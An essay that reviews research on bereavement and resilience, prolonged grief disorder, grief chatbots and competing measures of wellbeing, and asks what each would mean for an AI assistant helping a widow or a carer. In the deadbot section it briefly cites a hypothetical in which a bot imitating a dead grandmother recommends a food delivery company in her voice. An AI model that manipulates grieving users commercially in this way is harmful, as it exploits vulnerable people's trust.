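By 18 months, the chronic grievers and the chronically depressed had similar scores, but the second group had already been depressed before their spouses died. An assistant that met the widow only after the funeral couldn't tell which group she was in unless it asked what her life had been like before.

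The resilient group did grieve, reporting some yearning and other symptoms of grief at six months, about half as many as the chronic grievers did. Nesse, who worked on the same project, found that 13% of the bereaved said they had never had painful waves of missing their spouse, but about half of them also said they had felt grief or loneliness in the past month. He had hoped to find out how a lack of grief damages people's lives, but found no sign that it does.

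Quick recovery doesn't seem to be a sign of shallow love either. Before the death, the resilient group had rated their marriages about as highly as the people who later grieved for longer, and interviewers hadn't found them any colder. The chronic grievers had depended more on their spouses and on other people generally. The people with the worst marriages were mostly those who had been depressed before the death and then improved. Nesse reports that people with mixed feelings about their spouses tended to grieve less. A mild reaction may therefore sometimes reflect the marriage, but nobody could tell from the widow's mood in March how much she had loved her husband.

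Researchers disagree about how common resilience is. Many later studies used growth mixture models, which sort people into groups that each follow a typical curve over time. In *Resilience to Major Life Stressors Is Not as Common as Thought* (2016), Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar pointed out that these models had assumed both that everyone in a group changes in the same way and that people vary about as much in one group as in another. When Infurna and Luthar dropped both assumptions, resilience went from the most common pattern to the least common.

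Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2016), in *It's Not So Easy to Make Resilience Go Away*, replied that the new models sorted people less clearly and identified no one whom bereavement had harmed for long, which is hard to believe. This is a good objection to the new models, but it doesn't show that the old assumptions were true. The 2002 study avoided this problem by simply comparing each person's scores over time, though this required somewhat arbitrary cut-offs.

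*The Multidimensional Nature of Resilience to Spousal Loss* (2017), a later analysis of 421 widowed Australians, suggests that the share of people who appear resilient depends heavily on what researchers measure. About 66% were resilient in life satisfaction, but only 26% were in positive affect and 19% in negative affect. Only 8% were resilient on all three of these and two measures of health. An AI assessing the same group would therefore conclude that most were coping if it tracked life satisfaction, but that most needed help if it tracked negative affect.

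### When grief becomes a disorder

Psychiatrists now recognise prolonged grief disorder. *The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Nafarieh, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the criteria in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual. The bereaved person must long for the dead person or be persistently preoccupied with them, and must also feel intense emotional pain, such as guilt, numbness or a sense of having lost part of herself. The grief must seriously interfere with her life, last at least six months, and clearly exceed what her culture or religion expects. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, requires twelve months (*When the body speaks of loss*).

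Estimates of how common the disorder is vary widely. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic*, put it at about a quarter of people bereaved in those years. Eisma (2026) replied in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence* that, of the thirteen studies they used, nearly half relied on questionnaires designed for older definitions and at least ten recruited whoever was willing to take part. People who are suffering badly seem more likely to volunteer for research on grief, and an earlier review found a rate of 16% in volunteer samples and 5% in random ones. Eisma's figure of 3% to 4% for bereaved adults in general seems more believable. Even so, Nafarieh and colleagues found national estimates from 0.5% to 11.4%, depending on how researchers applied the criteria.

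Many cases also resolve. In one study that Nafarieh and colleagues describe, 7.3% of bereaved caregivers met the criteria after six months and 1.9% after three years.

People who don't recover from grief may be at serious risk. In *Grief trajectories and long-term health effects in bereaved relatives*, Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) followed 1,735 Danes who lost someone to a terminal illness. About 6% had severe symptoms of grief before the death, six months after it and three years after it. Over the next seven years, they died at 1.88 times the rate of those whose symptoms had stayed low, after adjustment for age, illness and education. The confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 3.21, so the true difference could be small. This group had also used more antidepressants and seen their doctors more often before the death, so grief may not have caused all of the extra deaths.

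Treatment works much better for these people than for most mourners. Nesse reports that treating ordinary grief does little good and can do harm, although Dale Larson and William Hoyt later argued that the evidence of harm was weak. For prolonged grief, Katherine Shear and colleagues tested a 16-session therapy in a trial of 395 people, published in 2016. About 83% of those who received the therapy and a placebo pill improved substantially, compared with 55% of those who received the placebo alone. An antidepressant added little to the therapy's effect on grief.

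### Is grief fitting, and does that make it good for her?

Suppose the widow could recover completely by the end of the month with no harm to her health. She might still feel that this would be wrong, and some philosophers think that feeling would be reasonable.

An emotion is fitting when it correctly reflects its object, as fear of a charging bull does and fear of a harmless spider doesn't. Whether an emotion is fitting is separate from whether it is useful or kind. A joke told at a funeral, for example, can be funny even though everybody should try not to laugh. Grief is fitting when someone has lost a person who mattered to them. In *Love, Death, Grief*, Schönherr (2019) distinguishes whether grief is fitting from whether it is rational all things considered. His example is a man who is more or less back to normal a month after losing his long-term partner and has found a new one a month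 after that. Recovering so quickly may be best for him, but it can still look as if he has failed to respond to something.

In *Love and Death*, Moller (2007) tries to explain what is missing when people recover quickly from a partner's death. He rejects the idea that they never really cared, because they made sacrifices for their partners and suffered over their partners' smallest misfortunes. People also recover surprisingly well from spinal injuries, and nobody concludes that they didn't care about walking. Moller worries that quick recovery may show we matter less to each other than we believe. If a baseball team does just as well after a player leaves, he was less important to it than he thought, and a husband might draw the same conclusion if he knew his wife would soon be happy without him. Moller also worries that, because we partly perceive value through our emotions, a widow who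 no longer feels her loss may no longer fully grasp it.

Moller supports this with an imaginary species, the Super-resilient. They would walk through fire for their spouses, but when one dies, the other shrugs and checks what is on television. Most people find this disturbing, so resilience seems to have some drawback. Moller also imagines the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as keenly after fifty years as after half an hour. He doesn't recommend being like them, and he accepts that our actual resilience may be best overall, claiming only that we have some reason to regret it.

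The comparison with a baseball team is unconvincing. A team values a player for what he contributes to winning, but a mother can matter enormously to her son and still hope that he will be happy after she dies. Moller's point about insight is better, though the widow may not need constant pain to understand what she has lost, and looking through photographs on their anniversary might be enough. Smuts, in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, thinks the real source of our dismay is simpler, namely that one day we will no longer care about the person we loved. But a widow can stop hurting and still care about her husband. She may still defend his reputation and keep the promise she made him about his brother.

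Michael Cholbi, who has written a book on the philosophy of grief, thinks that grief can benefit us by teaching us about ourselves. We grieve for people we have built our lives around, so a death forces us to work out who we are without them. The widow might discover that she never liked walking and went for her husband's company, or that she relied on him to stand up to her sister. This benefit is plausible, but Cholbi presents it as an opportunity that people can miss. Grieving for longer doesn't necessarily teach people more, since someone in her third year of chronic grief may have learned nothing new since the first, and someone who recovers in six weeks may have learned a lot.

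Berislav Marušić noticed that his grief for his mother soon faded, although the reason for it, her death, hadn't changed. If her death made his grief right in the first week, it is hard to see why it didn't a year later. That recovering was good for him doesn't explain this, because his grief was about her. Marušić thinks we can see from the outside that grief is a process that runs its course, but while grieving we see only the loss, and we can't fully reconcile the two views. Cholbi's account offers an answer. If grief is about a relationship that death has changed, and not only about the death, a person has less need to grieve after coming to terms with the change.

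None of this shows that fitting grief is good for the person who feels it. A passenger on a plane that is about to crash has good reason to be terrified, but she would be no worse off if she spent her last two minutes calm. Every newspaper reports deaths that it would be fitting to mourn, but nobody's life would go better if she mourned them all. To conclude that fitting grief is good for the griever, we need a further claim, such as that responding correctly to what matters is part of a good life. Hedonists will reject that claim, though people who would refuse Nozick's experience machine may accept it. Even if it is true, it doesn't tell us how much grief is best, since the Sub-resilient respond to their losses more fully than anyone and their lives are miserable.

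The idea of fittingness is more useful for judging how an AI relieves grief. If the assistant cheered the widow up by suggesting that her marriage hadn't been so happy, or by hiding her husband's photographs, it would be distorting or obscuring what she had lost. If she felt better because she went to the lunch and heard stories about him, she would still be aware of what she had lost. An AI that aimed only at affect balance would have no reason to prefer the lunch if the other methods improved her mood as much.

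### Chatbots that imitate the dead

An AI can also respond to grief by talking with the mourner as if it were the person who died. *Remember You* (2026), a study of people who use such "deadbots", describes how developers train them on the dead person's chat logs, emails, social media posts and voice recordings. They are also called griefbots and, in the subtitle of *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), "generative ghosts".

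Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, was a well-known early user of a chatbot that simulated a dead person. In 2020, eight years after his fiancée, Jessica, died, he gave a website called Project December a description of her and some of her old messages, and it produced a chatbot that wrote much as she had. He knew it wasn't her, felt it helped him, and talked to it less over the months. For a 2023 paper, Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, some of which simulated the dead person. Most described the bots as helpful, and they too knew they were talking to chatbots.

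These accounts are encouraging, but people who had a bad experience may be less willing to be interviewed, and those who felt better might have recovered anyway. The second problem is serious because Bonanno found that many bereaved people do well without help. To learn whether deadbots help, researchers would have to randomly assign bereaved people to use one or not, then follow both groups for at least a year. *Remember You* noted that even in-depth interviews about users' experiences were still scarce.

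Defenders of deadbots often appeal to the idea of continuing bonds, from a 1996 book by Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman. Many healthy people go on talking to a dead parent or asking themselves what they would have advised, though psychologists used to think that mourners had to detach from the dead. Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler argue that a chatbot could support such a bond and restore some of the everyday conversation a mourner has lost. If the widow may write letters to her husband, it isn't obvious why she shouldn't receive a reply she knows a machine has written.

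Nora Freya Lindemann, by contrast, argues that deadbots can interfere with grieving, and that regulators should treat them as medical devices. Nesse thinks mourners search for the dead much as they would for a missing child, and stop when the search keeps failing. If he is right, a bot that always answers might interfere with grieving by keeping the search going. This is speculative, but the people most at risk could also be the heaviest users, since chronic grievers tend to have been unusually dependent on their spouses.

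Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska worry about the dead as well as the living. In one of their imagined cases, a woman uses a free service to simulate her grandmother, and the bot starts recommending a food delivery company in her grandmother's voice. They want companies to respect the wishes of the person whose data they use, and to let users retire the bot in a dignified way. The widow's husband might have hated the idea of a bot speaking for him.

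Memory is another problem. *Remember You* asks how people's memories of the dead change as they keep using a deadbot. If the bot tells the widow that her husband had always wanted to see Norway, she may later be unsure whether he ever said so. Shear's therapy includes an imagined conversation with the dead person in which the patient speaks both parts. The widow would still get a reply from her husband, but it would come from her own knowledge of him. A general-purpose assistant could help her do the same by asking what he would have said. It shouldn't offer to imitate him, especially when she is talking to it until two in the morning. If she asks for an imitation, one short conversation clearly labelled as invented seems much less risky than an imitation she can talk to every night.

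### The widow at two months and at fourteen

At two months, the assistant should assume that the widow's grief is normal, however bad it is. It is too early to diagnose prolonged grief disorder under either manual. *Spousal Bereavement in Late Life* (Carr, Wortman and Nesse, 2006) concludes that most people are resilient after a loss and that interventions are often unnecessary. The assistant should still act at once if she talks about suicide, stops eating or starts drinking heavily. It should also ask whether she was depressed before her husband died.

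Otherwise, the assistant can be useful without trying to change how she feels about him. Nesse notes that much of the suffering after a death comes from practical changes, such as a lower income, a move, or losing touch with a circle of friends. It could help her claim his pension and find out how he used to bleed the radiators. In the Australian study, the strongest predictors of resilience were staying engaged in everyday activities and relationships. People who are coping better find both easier, so this doesn't prove that going out helps, but it is one more reason to encourage her to go on Sunday.

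She may laugh at the lunch and feel guilty about it afterwards. *Affect dynamics, bereavement and resilience to loss* found that in people who were coping well with the death of a spouse or child, having more good feelings didn't so reliably mean having fewer bad ones. The assistant can tell her that laughing is normal, but it shouldn't tell her that she needs to cry more or that she will suffer later if she doesn't "work through" her grief now.

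The fact that fourteen months have passed shouldn't by itself change the assistant's response much. If she cries on his birthday and still keeps his coat in the hall, she doesn't need treatment. If she has met someone else and is happy, the assistant has no reason to suggest that she is in denial. But if she longs for him nearly all day, can't accept that he is dead, and has stopped seeing friends or opening her post, the assistant should tell her that there is a treatment designed for grief like hers and help her find someone who offers it. The case for this is stronger if none of these problems has eased since the first winter. The assistant should also ask what her family and religion expect, since some communities mourn for longer than others.

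The assistant shouldn't diagnose her itself. Suppose 1,000 bereaved people use it and 40 have the disorder, in line with Eisma's estimate. If it correctly flags 90% of those 40 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 960, it will flag 36 people who have the disorder and 96 who don't. It would be reasonable to suggest an appointment to all 132, but telling them that their grief was an illness would be wrong for 96 of them, or nearly three in four.

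## Are feeling good and living well different things to measure?

Many of the widowed Australians did well on one measure of wellbeing and badly on another, and the same can happen to people who aren't bereaved. Suppose a woman has given up her job to look after her father, who has dementia. Most evenings she is exhausted and sad, but she says nothing she has done has mattered more. An assistant that aimed at affect balance would have a reason to steer her towards moving him into a care home, while one that aimed at eudaimonic wellbeing might help her keep looking after him. If cases like hers are rare, developers could choose whichever measure is cheapest and get much the same results. Some psychologists think such cases are rare, because people who feel good nearly always say they are living well too.

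### What the questionnaires ask

The best-known affect scale, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), lists ten pleasant and ten unpleasant feelings, which people rate from 1 to 5. The pleasant ones include "enthusiastic", "proud" and "alert", and the unpleasant ones include "scared", "ashamed" and "irritable". "Happy", "sad" and "calm" are not on the list, so a widow could be deeply sad all week and still get a fairly low score for negative affect. An AI that aimed at a high score for positive affect would have more reason to excite people than to help them feel peaceful.

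Ed Diener and colleagues' Satisfaction With Life Scale has five statements about life as a whole, each rated from 1 to 7. Carol Ryff thought that measures of happiness and satisfaction left out much of what philosophers and psychologists had meant by a good life, so in 1989 she published scales for six other qualities. One of them, environmental mastery, means being able to manage the demands of everyday life.

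Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships. Martela and Sheldon (2019) propose using these needs to assess eudaimonic wellbeing, partly because they help explain how economic and social conditions affect people. If a warehouse worker scores low on autonomy, for example, the next step is to look at how much say he has over his shifts.

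Tyler VanderWeele's flourishing index is the broadest of these measures. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) used a version with twelve questions, two for each of six areas of life. People answer each question from 0 to 10, and their score is the average. Some tests that developers now use to judge AI models draw on these areas.

| Instrument | What it covers | Sample item |
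|---|---|---|
| PANAS | Pleasant and unpleasant feelings | How far have you felt "inspired"? How far have you felt "jittery"? |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Overall judgment of one's life | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" |
| Ryff's psychological wellbeing scales | Autonomy, environmental mastery, personal growth, relationships, purpose, self-acceptance | "Some people wander aimlessly through life, but I am not one of them" |
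| Basic needs scales | Autonomy, competence, relationships | "I feel capable at what I do" |
| VanderWeele's flourishing index | Happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships, financial security | "I understand my purpose in life" |

The woman caring for her father might get a middling overall flourishing score, because strong answers on meaning and character would offset weak ones on happiness and health. An AI given only that score couldn't tell her from someone who gave moderate answers in every area.

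The questionnaires also overlap. In one of Ryff's self-acceptance items, people rate whether they are pleased with how their life story has turned out, which is hard to distinguish from life satisfaction. VanderWeele's index includes a life satisfaction question. Some of the correlation between "feeling good" and "living well" therefore comes from this overlap in the questions.

### The evidence that they are the same thing

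In 2008, Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King argued that the distinction between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing works better in philosophy than in science. They wrote that researchers had defined eudaimonia in many inconsistent ways, and that measures of the two kinds of wellbeing tended to correlate. They also worried that psychologists were ranking some people's happiness as nobler than other people's.

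Later studies tested the overlap with latent correlations, which estimate how closely two things would be related if researchers could measure both without error. In the simplest version, they divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities:

Latent correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If two questionnaires correlate 0.6 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the latent correlation is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

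Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring well-being*, asked 517 American adults about their life satisfaction, happiness and negative emotions. They also measured the five parts of Martin Seligman's PERMA model: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The latent correlation between the two sets of measures was 0.98. It was still 0.95 after they removed happiness and positive emotions, because those two are almost the same thing. They then looked for groups of people with distinctive patterns, such as a lot of meaning but little satisfaction, but found only groups that were low, medium or high on everything.

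Larger studies have similar results. Goodman and colleagues cite a latent correlation of 0.97 between positive feelings and positive functioning among 41,461 people. In a study of 7,617 people, David Disabato and colleagues found a correlation above 0.90 between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing in each of seven world regions.

These figures describe broad composites, and the individual parts are less closely related. In Goodman and colleagues' data, happiness correlated 0.72 with meaning and 0.49 with engagement. A correlation of 0.72 means happiness accounts for only about half the variance in meaning (0.72² = 0.52), so plenty of people will be noticeably higher on one than the other. Goodman and colleagues accept this, but they compare wellbeing to extraversion, which most psychologists treat as one trait even though being sociable and being assertive are different.

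The very high correlations also depend on the statistical method used, confirmatory factor analysis, which usually requires each set of answers to belong to only one kind of wellbeing. If good relationships are part of both kinds, this restriction makes the two kinds look more alike. Mohsen Joshanloo used a method without this restriction and found correlations between 0.36 and 0.60 among hedonic, psychological and social wellbeing. When Goodman and colleagues tried a similar method, the correlation fell from 0.98 to about 0.85. Relationships then grouped with happiness and satisfaction, while engagement, meaning and accomplishment formed a separate group.

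Genetic evidence also suggests that feeling good and living well overlap considerably. Baselmans and Bartels (2018), in *A genetic perspective on the relationship between eudaimonic –and hedonic well-being*, used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. About 222,000 people had rated how happy they were, and about 108,000 had rated how meaningful their lives felt. The ratings correlated at 0.53, and the genetic influences on them correlated at 0.78. However, the genetic variants in the analysis explained only about 6% of the differences between people in either rating. The high genetic correlation is therefore evidence of a large overlap in this small part, but it is little evidence about the rest, which includes most of what an assistant could change.

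How people answer questionnaires may explain some of the overlap. Someone who fills in both scales in a good mood may score higher on both, and someone in a hurry may give similar numbers throughout. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average correlation between life satisfaction and the other eleven questions in VanderWeele's index was 0.72 in Hong Kong and 0.24 in Kenya. The parts of a good life may go together more in Hong Kong, or people there may be more inclined to give every question the same number.

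A deeper problem is that these questionnaires mostly record whether people *feel* they are living well. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on statistics, accepts that eudaimonia includes motives and actions, but recommends that surveys measure only the feelings. A man on Nozick's experience machine who falsely believes he is raising a family and running a clinic would say that what he does is completely worthwhile, but Aristotle would have disagreed. So even if feeling good and feeling that one lives well were perfectly correlated, living well could still differ from both.

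### Happy lives and meaningful lives

Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2013) surveyed 397 American adults to find out how happy lives differ from meaningful ones. Happiness and meaning were strongly correlated (0.6 to 0.7). Among people whose lives were equally meaningful, those who could satisfy their needs and wants were happier. Among people who were equally happy, those who worried more, thought more about the past and future, and gave more to others found their lives more meaningful. The researchers concluded that happiness goes with being a "taker" and meaning with being a "giver".

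That conclusion is easy to misread. Suppose giving makes life more meaningful, and a meaningful life makes people happier. Givers could then be happier than other people overall, even if they were less happy than people whose lives were equally meaningful for other reasons. As with emodiversity, holding one measure constant while studying another that overlaps with it can reverse the result. The survey also can't show whether worry adds meaning or whether people with important responsibilities have more to worry about.

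Studies of particular activities avoid some of these problems. Mathew White and Paul Dolan (2009) asked 625 people to rate how pleasant and how rewarding each of the previous day's activities was. Time with children was relatively more rewarding than pleasant, and the reverse was true of watching television. An assistant that planned a parent's Saturday by pleasure alone would therefore schedule too little time with her children, judging by what she herself finds rewarding.

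The caring daughter shows the same thing over years. She may find it meaningful to look after her father but find most of the tasks, such as arguing with the pharmacy, neither pleasant nor worthwhile. An assistant could take over the argument with the pharmacy and leave her more time to sit with him. That would be good for both her mood and her sense of purpose, so the two measures can conflict over whether she should care for him without conflicting over how to help her.

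Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, compared hedonic wellbeing, life satisfaction, eudaimonia, the fulfilment of desires, and a list of worldly goods such as wealth, beauty and social status. To measure the fulfilment of desires, they asked people to name the six things they most wanted in life and rate to what extent they had each one. In three samples of between 303 and 504 people, all the measures were highly correlated, but generally not so highly that one could replace another. The measures also differed in how they related to personality and other traits.

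They illustrate the possible gaps with imaginary people. A man who loves sitcoms might feel wonderful but have few friends and create nothing. A monk who whips himself might be completely satisfied with a painful life. A creative genius whom everyone loves might be miserable because she has achieved less than she hoped. Such people may be too rare to affect a correlation much, but an assistant with a billion users would serve many of them.

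### Raising one without the other

Even a correlation of 0.98 wouldn't guarantee that an AI that raised happiness would also raise meaning. Suppose each person's scores have a part in common, C, which might reflect temperament and a secure childhood, and a part of their own:

Happiness = C + H

Meaning = C + M

If C, H and M are unrelated, and the variance of C is nine times that of either H or M, the correlation between happiness and meaning is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Suppose an app raises everyone's H by 2 points and lowers everyone's M by 2. Everybody is happier and finds life less meaningful, but the correlation is still 0.9, because shifting everyone's score by the same amount doesn't change how far each person is above or below the average.

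A correlation between happiness and meaning across people mostly reflects the causes that already make people differ, and a new technology can affect happiness and meaning through other causes. A company that tested its assistant by checking that happy users also reported meaningful lives could therefore miss that the assistant was making their lives less meaningful. It would need to randomly assign people to use the assistant or not, then measure happiness and meaning separately in both groups.

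Lotteries can show how money affects wellbeing because chance decides who wins. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) studied Swedish lottery players many years after the draw. Winning a large prize made people more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were considerably smaller, even though happiness and life satisfaction are closely related measures.

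Some research suggests that helping people live well is the better way to help them feel good. Baselmans and Bartels cite studies that found stronger evidence that living well (eudaimonic wellbeing) leads to feeling good (hedonic wellbeing) than the reverse. If this is right, an assistant that helped a lonely man join a choir or finish his apprenticeship would often improve his mood too. But these studies didn't randomly assign people to have more purpose, so something else, such as recovering from an illness, may have raised first their sense of purpose and then their mood.

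### A cautionary tale about genes

In 2013, Barbara Fredrickson, Steven Cole and colleagues seemed to have found evidence for the distinction that didn't depend on questionnaires. They measured the activity of 53 genes in blood from 80 healthy adults. Under long-term stress, the genes involved in inflammation tend to become more active and the genes that help fight viruses tend to become less active. People with more eudaimonic wellbeing showed less of this pattern, while those with more hedonic wellbeing showed more of it. Newspapers reported that the body responds differently to good and bad kinds of happiness.

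Nicholas Brown, James Coyne and colleagues reanalysed the data the following year. The participants had answered 14 questions, 3 of which counted as hedonic and 11 as eudaimonic. Brown and colleagues found that the answers didn't fall into those two groups. They then repeated the gene analysis for all 8,191 ways of dividing the 14 questions in two. About 69% of the divisions gave statistically significant results for both groups of questions. If the method had worked properly, only 0.25% would have done so by chance (5% of 5%). The method also produced many significant results when they replaced people's answers with random numbers.

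Fredrickson's group replied with *Psychological Well-Being and the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity*, which reported the link with eudaimonic wellbeing in two further samples, using a different statistical method and, in one analysis, Ryff's scales. Hedonic wellbeing no longer had a separate association with the genes, so the results no longer supported the claim that pleasure is bad for the body. The critics were still not persuaded, and in *More Questions than Answers* they found that the survey questions still didn't divide clearly into hedonic and eudaimonic ones.

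The gene studies relied on questionnaires to decide who was living well. A biological marker can't be a better guide to a meaningful life than the answers researchers used to identify it, at least until it predicts something else we care about. This limits what developers would gain by training an AI on a blood test or a heart monitor, even though these look more objective than a questionnaire.

### Psychologically rich lives

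Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate think a psychologically rich life is a third kind of good life, distinct from a happy or a meaningful one. It is full of varied, interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. People who take the questionnaire for it say whether they have many personal stories to tell and whether their life would make a good novel or film. A woman who has lived in four countries, changed careers twice and been through a divorce might score highly even if she was often unhappy and never found a cause to serve.

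Psychological richness is the measure of a whole life that comes closest to emotional range. Rich experiences can be unpleasant, and Oishi and Westgate report that people with richer lives tend to feel both positive and negative emotions more intensely. But rich experiences must also be interesting and teach people something. A man who feels anger, envy, boredom and relief in the same traffic jam every day has high emodiversity but a dull life. Emodiversity also did not predict eudaimonic wellbeing in the American study described earlier, so varied feelings are not a good sign of purpose either.

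Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries which life they would choose if they could have only one. In nearly every country, most people chose a happy life, usually followed by a meaningful one, and about 7% to 17% chose a psychologically rich one. In another study, they asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer, rather than happier or more meaningful.

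People who have to choose one kind of life show what they put first, but those who put happiness first may still want some adventure. The regret study suggests that many do. However, wanting an interesting life in the abstract is easier than wanting the particular troubles that make it interesting. Someone who regrets not moving to Brazil may not picture the lonely first winter in São Paulo.

Some evidence suggests that richness can change separately from happiness and meaning. Students who spent a term abroad described their lives as richer afterwards than students who had stayed on campus, but not as happier or more meaningful. They had chosen to go, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. An assistant that measured only happiness and meaning would have seen no benefit in the trip. One that maximised richness for everyone would do worse, because it would keep disrupting the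 lives of the large majority who would choose something else over richness.

### How countries compare

The Global Flourishing Study is the largest attempt to measure many of these things at once. Its first wave covered 202,898 people in 22 countries, and the researchers plan to survey them every year for five years. VanderWeele and colleagues calculated each country's average on the flourishing index with and without its two questions about money worries. Indonesia came top both times, with 8.10 on the full index, and Japan came last with 5.89. In between, the two questions changed the order considerably.

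| Country | Place without financial questions | Place with financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 2 | 4 |
| Poland | 8 | 5 |
| Brazil | 9 | 15 |
| India | 12 | 19 |
| Hong Kong | 16 | 11 |
| Sweden | 18 | 13 |

Some of these moves mean little because the countries in the middle are so close together. On the full index, Hong Kong, the United States and Sweden differ by only 0.02. But the table shows how much a composite depends on its components. The full index gives financial security a sixth of the total weight, and no research has established that this is the right share. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether financial security is part of wellbeing or only a cause of it.

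The choice of a single question can change the results even more. The World Happiness Report, which Finland topped in 2026 for the ninth year running, ranks countries by Cantril's ladder. People imagine a ladder with their best possible life at the top and their worst at the bottom, and say which step they are on. Padgett and colleagues point out that Sweden does very well on this question but less well on life satisfaction and flourishing, while Indonesia and the Philippines do well on both of these. They suggest that the ladder makes people think about money and status. Their own results support this only in part, because in 14 of the 22 countries, people's answers about money worries were more closely related to life satisfaction than to the ladder.

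Individual countries also score very unevenly across measures. Kenya scores relatively high on sense of purpose but low on life satisfaction. Japan has the lowest average of the 22 countries on purpose, meaning, optimism and several other measures, but its people report comparatively little pain and anxiety. An AI advising the Japanese government would find less to do than in many other countries if it aimed to reduce distress, but more than in any of the other 21 if it aimed to increase purpose.

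In the study, people in richer countries tended to report less meaning. VanderWeele and colleagues don't claim that wealth destroys meaning, and they warn against ranking countries by their averages, because people in different countries may understand a question or use a scale differently. Japanese people, for instance, may avoid extreme numbers. That can't fully explain Japan's low scores, though, since the same pattern appears in questions with only two possible answers.

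The study also gives a good reason not to base advice on a correlation alone. Adults who were abused as children were more likely to volunteer, give to charity and help strangers, but less likely to say they showed love and care. It would be wrong to conclude from this that abuse improves character. An AI that aimed only to increase volunteering could not recognise that something had gone wrong in these adults' lives.

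### What governments measure

In *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), the OECD treats life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia as three separate parts of subjective wellbeing, each valuable in itself. Its statisticians think questions about meaning measure something that questions about life satisfaction miss. The report says close to 90% of OECD countries now ask about life satisfaction in national surveys, but only seven regularly ask the question the statisticians recommend about meaning.

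The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) reduce the recommended minimum to three questions, which take about a minute. People rate how satisfied they are with life, how worthwhile the things they do are, and how much pain they have felt over the past week. If a survey has room for only one question, it should be the one on life satisfaction. The pain question covers emotional as well as physical pain, so the widow could answer 8 even if she were physically well.

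In the OECD's minimum set, a question about pain replaced three questions about how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before. The OECD still recommends such questions for large surveys. Because yesterday may have been unusual for any one person, its current set of them needs at least 2,000 respondents and preferably 5,000. Pain also works better than other feelings as a single question, because no one emotion can represent all the others. These reasons make sense for a national survey, but the change leaves the minimum set without any question about pleasant feelings.

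An AI assistant can ask the same person how she feels on a hundred different days, so one unusual day won't distort the results, but it has only her life to learn from when it tries to work out what helped. It could use the OECD's longer set of questions about how happy, calm, worried and sad people felt. It should be careful with the longer set about eudaimonia, though, because it leaves out relationships. The OECD omitted them only because it plans separate guidelines on social connections. A developer who copied the list without knowing this could build an assistant that considered people's growth and accomplishments but ignored their friendships.

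The guidelines also recommend reporting how many people score 4 or below on life satisfaction, as well as the average, which can hide severe suffering. The OECD describes unpleasant feelings as normal and even healthy, but treats it as a bad outcome when they outweigh the pleasant ones.

### Wellbeing-adjusted life years

Governments that want to compare a bereavement service with a new bus route need a common unit. One option is the wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY), a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one year.

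WELLBYs = change in life satisfaction × number of people × number of years

Suppose a bereavement group raises the life satisfaction of 20 widows from 4 to 5.5 for two years, producing 1.5 × 20 × 2, or 60 WELLBYs. In 2021 the British Treasury suggested valuing each WELLBY at £13,000, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000, so the group would be worth about £780,000. If it cost £50,000 to run, it would be very good value. An AI could use the same calculation to decide how to spend a charity's money, and it would at least have to consider how long each benefit lasts.

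The WELLBY counts feelings and meaning only to the extent that they affect how satisfied people are with their lives. If the caring daughter rates her life 6 before and after the assistant arranges some help, the WELLBY calculation shows no benefit, even if she now sleeps through the night and has stopped dreading the mornings. It also treats a move from 2 to 3 as equal to a move from 8 to 9, although the two steps may not be the same size and many people would give priority to the person at 2.

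To measure the benefit of saving a life, we also have to choose a neutral point, the level of satisfaction that is no better than being dead. Suppose an operation gives a man ten more years at a satisfaction of 5. The operation produces 50 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, 30 if it is 2, and none if it is 5. Surveys don't settle where the neutral point is, and someone who rates their satisfaction at 2 may very much want to go on living.

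Finally, the calculation includes only people who can answer the question. The daughter's father can no longer say how satisfied he is with his life, though he plainly enjoys it when she sings to him. Unless somebody estimates a score for him, moving him to a home where no one sings would not count as a loss.

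## What do people themselves want to feel?

Composite measures such as the flourishing index require somebody to decide how much good feeling counts compared with meaning, health and money. A developer who doesn't want to decide this for a billion people could build an assistant that asks each of them. If the woman caring for her father says she would rather be tired and useful than rested with nothing to do, the assistant would help her go on caring for him. This is roughly what desire theories of wellbeing recommend. Asking people could settle the choice between positive feeling and emotional range, provided they know what they want and getting it is good for them.

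### How people would like to feel

Psychologists use the term "ideal affect" for the feelings a person would like to have. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, combined 124 datasets on more than 31,000 people, over half of them in the United States. Participants rated how much they felt different emotions in a typical week, and how much they would ideally like to feel them, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("all the time").

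| Feelings | Actual | Ideal | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited and similar | 2.76 | 3.54 | 0.44 |
| Happy and similar | 3.20 | 4.23 | 0.28 |
| Calm and similar | 3.06 | 3.95 | 0.28 |
| Dull and similar | 2.72 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
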